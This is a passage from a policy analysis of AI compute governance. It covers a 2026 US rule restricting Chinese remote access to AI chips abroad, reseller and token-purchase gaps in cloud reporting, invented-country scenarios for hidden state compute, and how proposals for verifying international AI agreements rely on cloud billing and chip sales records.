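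The threshold is therefore far lower than the GPT-4-sized one that Egan and Heim suggested. At $3 an hour, 758 chips cost about $1.6 million a month. But because TPP measures speed, the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long they rent them. On its face, a customer renting 1,000 H100s for a day is above the threshold, while one renting 500 all year is below it despite using about 180 times as many accelerator-hours.

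It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese tenant separately or to all of a site's Chinese tenants together. The introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". If tenants are counted together, ten startups with 100 H100s each would put the data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the counting method as key subjects for public comments, which the Bureau is accepting until January 19, 2027.

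### Five countries and a report on American hardware

The second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who ultimately rents them. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the US are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

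Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor files them, so Dell would file the report when it ships servers to an AWS site in São Paulo. If AWS moves the chips there itself, it would presumably file the report.

These reports would still help inspectors, even though they cover shipments and not tenants. If the reports show that AWS has received 10,000 accelerators in São Paulo, the site can supply at most 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a thirty-day month. A provider that reported more than that would have made a mistake, and one that reported only 1 million would have to explain how the other chips were used.

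The exclusion may also change who runs the machines. A Brazilian cloud company must now apply for a license to buy chips that AWS can bring in by filing a report. If licenses are slow, customers in São Paulo will find more capacity at AWS, which raises L (foreign-run compute at home) relative to O (domestic-run compute at home). That would raise Brazil's visible share if AWS had to report its local rentals. But a Brazilian company that can't get a license might buy Chinese accelerators instead, and its customers' hours would then remain in O.

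### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule formally ends an earlier plan that would have counted chips in many more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and limits that varied by country group. It would also have controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

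Small buyers could have used an exception with an annual limit. According to a summary on JD Supra, a buyer would have had to tell the Bureau when it reached the limit, and shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more would have required a notification. That threshold is only about 200 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have given the US government a fairly complete picture of new chips in many countries, but not a list of who rented them.

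The 2026 rule focuses on Chinese customers and five countries. It adds almost nothing to what provider reports would cover in the rest of the world, for example when a Kenyan or Polish company rents from a local operator.

### Records created and rentals ended

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 10,000 accelerators to a Chinese company, which uses 7.2 million accelerator-hours a month. Before November, no American company needed to know who the tenant was. If the operator now applies for a license, it will have to tell the US government about the site, the chips and the customer. If the Bureau grants it, the US will know about a large Chinese rental it might otherwise have missed, but it will know the hours used only if the license requires the operator to report them.

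If the Bureau refuses the license, or the operator drops the tenant rather than apply, the rental ends. The Chinese company may then use domestic chips, buy smuggled ones, or divide its work among sites below the threshold. In the first two cases, the hours move from China's A to its O, and no foreign company can report them. The government could therefore learn of 7.2 million hours a month from a license application just before those hours leave the foreign rental market.

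An international inspector might not get even that record. US law generally keeps license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

So far the rule seems to be ending or delaying more rentals than it documents. Nanos and colleagues, in an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At $3 an hour per accelerator, that would rent about 160,000 accelerators for three years.

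These reports cover barely two weeks, and some of the delayed business could resume once operators get licenses. SemiAnalysis also sells data on where chips go, and much of its evidence is private. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, where companies can use them instead of renting abroad. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

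The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, thinks the gap between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centers ("US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development"). SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese labs may train models at home and use overseas chips to run them for customers. Running a model can be split among small, separate sites more easily than training one, so those rentals would be more likely to stay under 12,000,000 TPP.

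### Reactions abroad and in Congress

In July 2025, more than a year before the American rule, Malaysia began requiring companies to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting or transshipping advanced AI chips of US origin. This helps keep chips from leaving the country but doesn't affect a Chinese company that uses chips in Johor over the internet. The new American rule puts more pressure on Malaysia, because the Bureau says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or lower their status in US export controls.

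Singapore is reviewing the US rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the US released it, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Lawyers and analysts have several objections to the rule. Morrison Foerster says it makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier Chinese rentals were legal, which could expose operators to penalties for business they thought was allowed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, argues that Malaysian data centers became a source of computing for China through a system the US government itself chose, for good reasons. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions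 but thinks badly designed ones would harm American interests. The rule's drafting was also unusual, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step. The House had already passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22 in January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let the Bureau directly regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The Bureau would no longer need to base a license requirement on the movement of chips,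 so it could also regulate Chinese customers' use of data centers in Virginia.

The Senate hasn't voted on the Remote Access Security Act, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lawmakers could pass it again or put similar language in another law. On December 3 they were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defense bill, as The Washington Sun reported in "Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls". Even if the act passed, the Bureau would have to write a separate rule before anyone had to report anything.

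### Resellers

Tencent reportedly got its chips in Osaka through an intermediary, so even Datasection's contract might not have named Tencent. The new rule handles this better than an ordinary provider report would, because it covers indirect access and requires ownership checks. But it still depends on what each company in the chain knows and is willing to record.

A customer can also keep each site under the threshold by splitting an order among resellers. A Chinese company could, for example, rent 2,000 H100s through three resellers, each using a different data center with no link to the others. Each site would supply about 667 chips, or 10.6 million TPP, and none would need a license. The arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between the chips, but it would work well enough for answering users' questions.

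A hidden reseller distorts the figures for two countries when inspectors check state declarations against provider reports. Suppose organizations in Singapore use 2 million accelerator-hours in a month and Singapore declares that amount. American providers report 3 million for customers in Singapore, because one of those customers resold 1 million hours to a company in Shanghai. Inspectors would wrongly suspect Singapore of hiding a third of its use, and they would miss 1 million hours of Chinese use. To prevent this, provider reports would need a field for resold hours, and resellers would have to name their customers.

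### Buying tokens instead of renting chips

A company can often use AI without renting any chips, by sending its text to a model run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and paying for each token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. The developer decides how many chips to use and shares them among thousands of customers.

If the Brazilian firm cancels its rental of 1,000 chips and buys tokens from OpenAI instead, its 720,000 accelerator-hours disappear from the Brazilian total in the provider reports. OpenAI may rent more chips to handle the extra work, but the cloud company's records will list them under OpenAI, an American customer.

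Brazil's visible share depends on how the declaration treats these services. In the earlier example, Brazil used 5 million hours and foreign companies reported 4 million of them. If the total includes the computing behind purchased tokens, and the firm's work still takes 720,000 hours, the visible share falls from 80 percent to 66. If the total leaves out that computing, the share falls only to 77 percent, but both the reported hours and the total then omit a large purchase of foreign AI. An inspection agreement would have to specify one of these definitions before anyone could compare the numbers.

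The available figures suggest that use of model services is growing very fast. OpenAI said that other companies' software sent and received 300 million tokens a minute through the programming interface to its models in late 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, a twentyfold rise in under two years. Google's equivalent figure rose from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to more than 10 billion in the fourth. The venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies' annual spending on these services rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion between late 2024 and mid-2025. By comparison, AWS's revenue grew 20 percent in 2025.

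Token counts exaggerate the growth in computing, because newer models generate long chains of reasoning before answering and newer chips produce tokens more efficiently. None of the figures separates foreign customers from American ones. The volumes are still large. If one accelerator handles 1,000 tokens a second, Google's 10 billion a minute would occupy about 167,000 accelerators, three times as many as the three Chinese rentals above. The real number may be several times lower, since models process input much faster than they generate output.

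Some sales of model services would be easy to add to a provider report. A bank in São Paulo that uses Claude through AWS has an AWS account, and its bill lists the number of tokens. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, only Anthropic has that information. In both cases, inspectors would need a way to convert tokens into accelerator-hours. The conversion depends on the model, the chip and how many customers share the chip, and developers treat much of this as a trade secret.

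The 12,000,000 TPP threshold is also hard to apply to tokens, because customers of a shared model aren't assigned particular chips. Chinese companies can't easily buy tokens for the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies with majority Chinese ownership. But Chinese developers sell their own models' output abroad. When a Brazilian shop buys tokens from Alibaba and the model runs on rented chips in Malaysia, the Malaysian operator's customer is Alibaba, so the shop's computing would count as Chinese in the operator's records.

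## How far the visible share could fall and what that does to the check on state declarations

Nobody publishes enough data to forecast the visible share for a real country, but varying the inputs for an invented country shows which of them matter. In the example used earlier, domestic operators ran 20 of every 100 units of the country's AI compute (O), foreign companies ran 30 inside the country (L), and its customers rented 50 abroad (A). The visible share was 80 percent if provider reports covered every foreign-run hour.

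### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first scenario, American providers keep building inside the country, and customers move most of the computing they rent abroad into the country without changing supplier. In the second, local companies take over a third of that foreign-run local compute through sovereign clouds, as S3NS does with Google's software. In the third, the state and domestic companies build and run most of the country's capacity themselves. Each column adds up to 100 units, whatever the country's total is by then.

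| | Now | 1. US providers grow locally | 2. Local companies run the sovereign clouds | 3. The state and domestic companies run most capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O: at home, domestic operators | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| L: at home, foreign operators | 30 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A: abroad, foreign operators | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Visible share if vL = 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Visible share if vL = 0.5 | 65% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
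| Visible share if vL = 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Only one input has any measurement behind it:

| Input | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-run share of compute at home now, 60% | Measured, but loosely | Richardson and colleagues' data allow 49 to 85 percent of investment outside the US in 2024 |
| A now | Assumed | No public series gives it |
| O, L and A in 2030 | Assumed | Chosen to fit each scenario |
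| vL | Assumed | 1 if a reporting rule covers foreign subsidiaries; 0 if it doesn't and they own all the local machines |
| vA = 1 | Assumed | Resale and reporting thresholds would lower it |

Foreign companies run 75 percent of domestic compute in the first scenario, 50 percent in the second and 22 percent in the third. The first two figures are within the measured range for 2024, so the data can't rule out that the average country was already close to the second scenario that year.

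vL can change the visible share more than any other input, as long as foreign companies run most of the local machines. In the first scenario, a fall in vL from 1 to 0 lowers the visible share by 60 points. Moving 20 units from L to O lowers it by 20, halving vA lowers it by 10, and moving units from A to L changes nothing by itself. In the third scenario, the growth of O has already lowered the visible share by 50 points, and a fall in vL can lower it by only 20 more. If vL is 0, the first two scenarios have the same visible share, because inspectors learn as little from an AWS subsidiary that discloses nothing as from a French company. A legislature can change vL by rewording a rule, but raising O from 20 to 70 percent takes years of construction.

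As in the earlier example, the reports could grow even while the visible share falls. If the country's compute doubled every year for four years, to 1,600 units, the reports would cover 480 units in the third scenario with vL at 1 and leave 1,120 unreported.

### Deloitte's forecast

The consultancy Deloitte predicts that the share of AI compute managed by companies outside the US and China "will likely double from its current 10%" by 2030. It also expects governments and companies to commit more than $100 billion to sovereign AI compute in 2026. Deloitte offers no model to support the predicted doubling, and it sells advice to companies worried about technological dependence.

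The 10 percent figure comes from a New York Times article about the Oxford count of cloud regions, so it may not be a share of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to divide the world's 20.2 million AI chips by owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies, mainly the American hyperscalers, and 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million, or 17 percent, belong to a mix of foreign companies and American ones such as CoreWeave, so it is plausible that companies outside the US and China own 10 percent of the chips.

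Comparing the forecast with the scenarios requires an estimate of how much of the world's compute is used by customers outside the US and China. Epoch AI's location figures put about 18 percent of world compute outside the two countries. Suppose those customers rent another 12 percent in the US, for a total of 30 percent. If companies outside the US and China manage compute equal to 10 of those 30 percentage points, O is at most a third of the customers' use. If they manage 20 points in 2030, O is at most two-thirds, close to the third scenario. If the customers' share of world compute has also grown to 40 percent by then, O is at most half, between the second and third scenarios. These are upper limits because some of the companies rent to Americans, as Nscale does to Microsoft, or to customers in other countries.

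Recent sales give the forecast some support. According to Epoch AI, "sovereign AI" projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. When the world's chip stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 percent of the chips at year's end are new, so a group's share of the stock soon approaches its share of sales. Companies outside the US and China would need roughly a fifth of new chips for a few years to reach Deloitte's 20 percent. But Nvidia's category can include sites that American companies operate, and its sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

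Ownership data up to the end of 2025 show the opposite trend, with the five largest American owners gaining eight percentage points in under two years. Nvidia did say that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, as Epoch AI notes, but those customers include American neoclouds. Synergy Research Group, which has the nearest independent projection, expects the US to keep well over half of all data-center capacity for the next five years. That projection measures capacity by location and includes every kind of computing, so it doesn't contradict Deloitte's. A doubling by 2030 is possible, but there is little sign yet that it has begun.

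### Hiding 40 units

The invented country's use has now tripled to 300 units, with 90 in O, 150 in L and 60 in A. One unit is the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia H100s. The government wants to hide 40 units, so it declares 260.

If the state declares only this total of 260 units, the check fails. Foreign companies report only 210 units, so inspectors have no reason for suspicion even if all 40 hidden units are rented from AWS. An inspection agreement would therefore have to require states to declare rentals separately from their own machines.

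| Where the 40 units are | Declared | Foreign companies report | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with only a total declared | 260 in total | 210 | No |
| In rentals, vL = 1 | 170 in rentals | 210 | Yes |
| In rentals, vL = 0.5 | 170 in rentals | 135 | No |
| In domestic data centers, vL = 1 | 210 in rentals, 50 in O | 210 | No |

In the last row, the government has declared its rentals honestly and the figures match exactly. As with Brazil's state-owned site, the missing machines have no foreign operator, so better reports on L and A wouldn't help.

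The size of O matters more than the visible share when a government tries to hide compute in domestic data centers. Before the country's use tripled, O was 20 units, so a government that wanted to hide 40 would have had to put at least half of them in rentals, where the reports might have exposed them. With O at 90, all 40 fit in domestic data centers, and the government can still declare the other 50. The room to hide compute there grew four and a half times, while the visible share fell only from 80 to 70 percent.

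The check has some value even against a government that knows the check's limits. A ministry that can't safely rent 40,000 chips in secret has to buy and house them, which takes longer and leaves other traces.

### Whether only the largest clusters matter

One objection is that a country's average matters little for an agreement on advanced AI, which would mainly concern clusters large enough to train leading models. Few states have such clusters. The number of accelerators Brazilian banks rent, for example, would be irrelevant to it.

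The five largest AI data centers by power on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States and have American owners. The largest site it has found elsewhere is in Johor, Malaysia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates the site's capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents, up from 34,000 at the end of 2024. That is more than twice the capacity planned for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. The site's developer is DayOne, a Singapore company that began as the international arm of the Chinese data-center firm GDS. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and it inferred from the state of construction in April that the last four buildings were running by October.

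The public can't tell whether any American company has usage records for the largest known cluster outside the US and China. If Chinese companies rented the whole site, they would gain compute equal to more than a quarter of what China had at home at the end of 2025. The US government may learn more through license applications under its November 2026 rule.

Stargate UAE is easier to classify because OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to operate it. But if the UAE goes ahead with splitting the campus into several sites, inspectors would have more places to visit, and the additional sites might have different operators.

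Epoch AI's list is also incomplete. It covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It mainly includes sites planned for 100 megawatts or more, though Epoch AI uses a lower threshold outside the US. A 20-megawatt government cluster could easily be missing.

How much the objection weakens the case for country totals depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each of the 40,000 hidden chips averages 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform:

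40,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

They would pass 10²⁵ operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁷. Under the higher limit, inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen sites, and the visible share of ordinary rentals would hardly matter. But one of the proposals would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so small public clusters and ordinary commercial rentals would count.

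Koopmanschap and Barten also expect limits to fall over time, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. The clusters that matter would become smaller and more numerous, and more states would have them. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would exceed that. The large-cluster objection is fairly strong today but will probably be weaker by 2030.

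### What verification papers assume about cloud records

Recent papers on verifying AI agreements mostly give cloud records a supporting role. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two would make compute providers identify their customers, five include some reporting of compute use, and six would track chip production.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) relies on providers more than most proposals do. Companies such as AWS, Microsoft and Google would verify large customers, log their use and refuse unverified ones, and regulators would inspect the logs. The scheme assumes that anyone who needs a lot of compute has to rent it, which isn't true of a ministry with its own chips.

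*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing and usage records as one of the few monitoring methods that governments could use now, but says their main limitation is that they are incomplete. The records don't cover machines that organizations run for themselves, and each provider sees only its own customers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure. Twice a year, cloud companies would calculate each large customer's total operations from allocation logs and bills, then send the results to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and think it would probably need a system for sharing information among providers.

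Other papers hardly rely on provider reports. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking declared compute from finding undeclared compute, and describe six methods that could contribute to both. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms, and the closest to a provider report is the use of financial intelligence to detect chip rentals. Scher treats a secret state project with its own data centers as one of three main threats, and such a project would have no rentals to detect.

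None of these designs depends on American cloud companies seeing most of a country's compute, so a falling visible share would do less damage to a full inspection system than to a cheap early check. But the full systems don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say cheaters could probably get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress, and Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If states reached an agreement in 2028, billing records might be among the few technical sources ready to use.

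### Sales and export records

The main reply to the loss of rental records is that sales records cover the part of the total that provider reports leave out. Most sovereign sites outside China still use American-designed chips, which someone sold and shipped even if nobody rents them out. In the invented country, the government declared 50 units in O. If sellers' records showed that its agencies and domestic companies had bought chips amounting to 90 units, inspectors would find the missing 40.

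*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) relies on such records from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and server makers for some assurance against secret state projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) favors tracking chips over searching for data centers, because inspectors may not find every data center that matters.

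Tracking works because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three companies make the memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Their proposal is much more ambitious than collecting invoices, but smaller clusters wouldn't make it unworkable.

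Chips already sold are a harder problem. After tracing what they could from public sources, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for worldwide. The 40,000 hidden chips would be only 4 percent of that remainder, so a global tally couldn't reveal that one state was hiding them. Inspectors would need records by country, but Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't give the chips' locations. The US government has license applications and export filings, but these add up shipments over time and don't show what is at a site today.

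Satellites can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one in the sample. The government in the example might be caught if it put all 40,000 chips in one building. Ten sites with 4,000 each would be much harder to find, though less convenient for training a single model.

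### Resale and domestic chips

Once a chip is resold, the original sales record no longer shows who owns it. Nvidia sells some chips directly and many through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors that supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald say that following every chip through this network isn't feasible. Under current US law, Nvidia generally isn't responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows the reseller plans to divert the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, since sellers can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures.

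Even a physical count can fail if inspectors are shown fake servers. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers while the real servers were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

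Smuggling on that scale has mostly served China. For a country such as Poland or Japan, which openly buys the chips for its public clusters from known suppliers, sales records should be fairly good evidence. A government there could still buy secretly through resellers abroad, but 40,000 chips cost over a billion dollars and would be a large purchase to conceal.

Domestic chips limit the check more in China. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. It estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times what the invented government hid. No American sales record covers the Huawei chips there, so inspectors would need records from Huawei and its manufacturers,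 which China would have to agree to open.

The reply is therefore strong for most countries today and weak for China. It will weaken elsewhere if Huawei begins to export in volume. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect chip production to spread to many more companies in the next few years. Ansari is more worried, and argues that the period in which governments can use the concentration of chip production is already shrinking.

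While the dependence lasts, the US could use it to get rental records from foreign companies too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an export license could limit how much compute a foreign cloud company provides to certain customers, with audits of its usage records to check compliance. A Japanese or Indian operator might then have to report on its customers as an American one would. If half of O in the third scenario came under such conditions, the visible share would rise from 30 to 65 percent. A ministry using its own machines has no customers to report, but the license could require an inventory, as the US already requires of some approved data centers abroad. But many governments pay for sovereign compute partly to keep such information from Washington, so this condition would give them a reason to buy Huawei's chips once they could.
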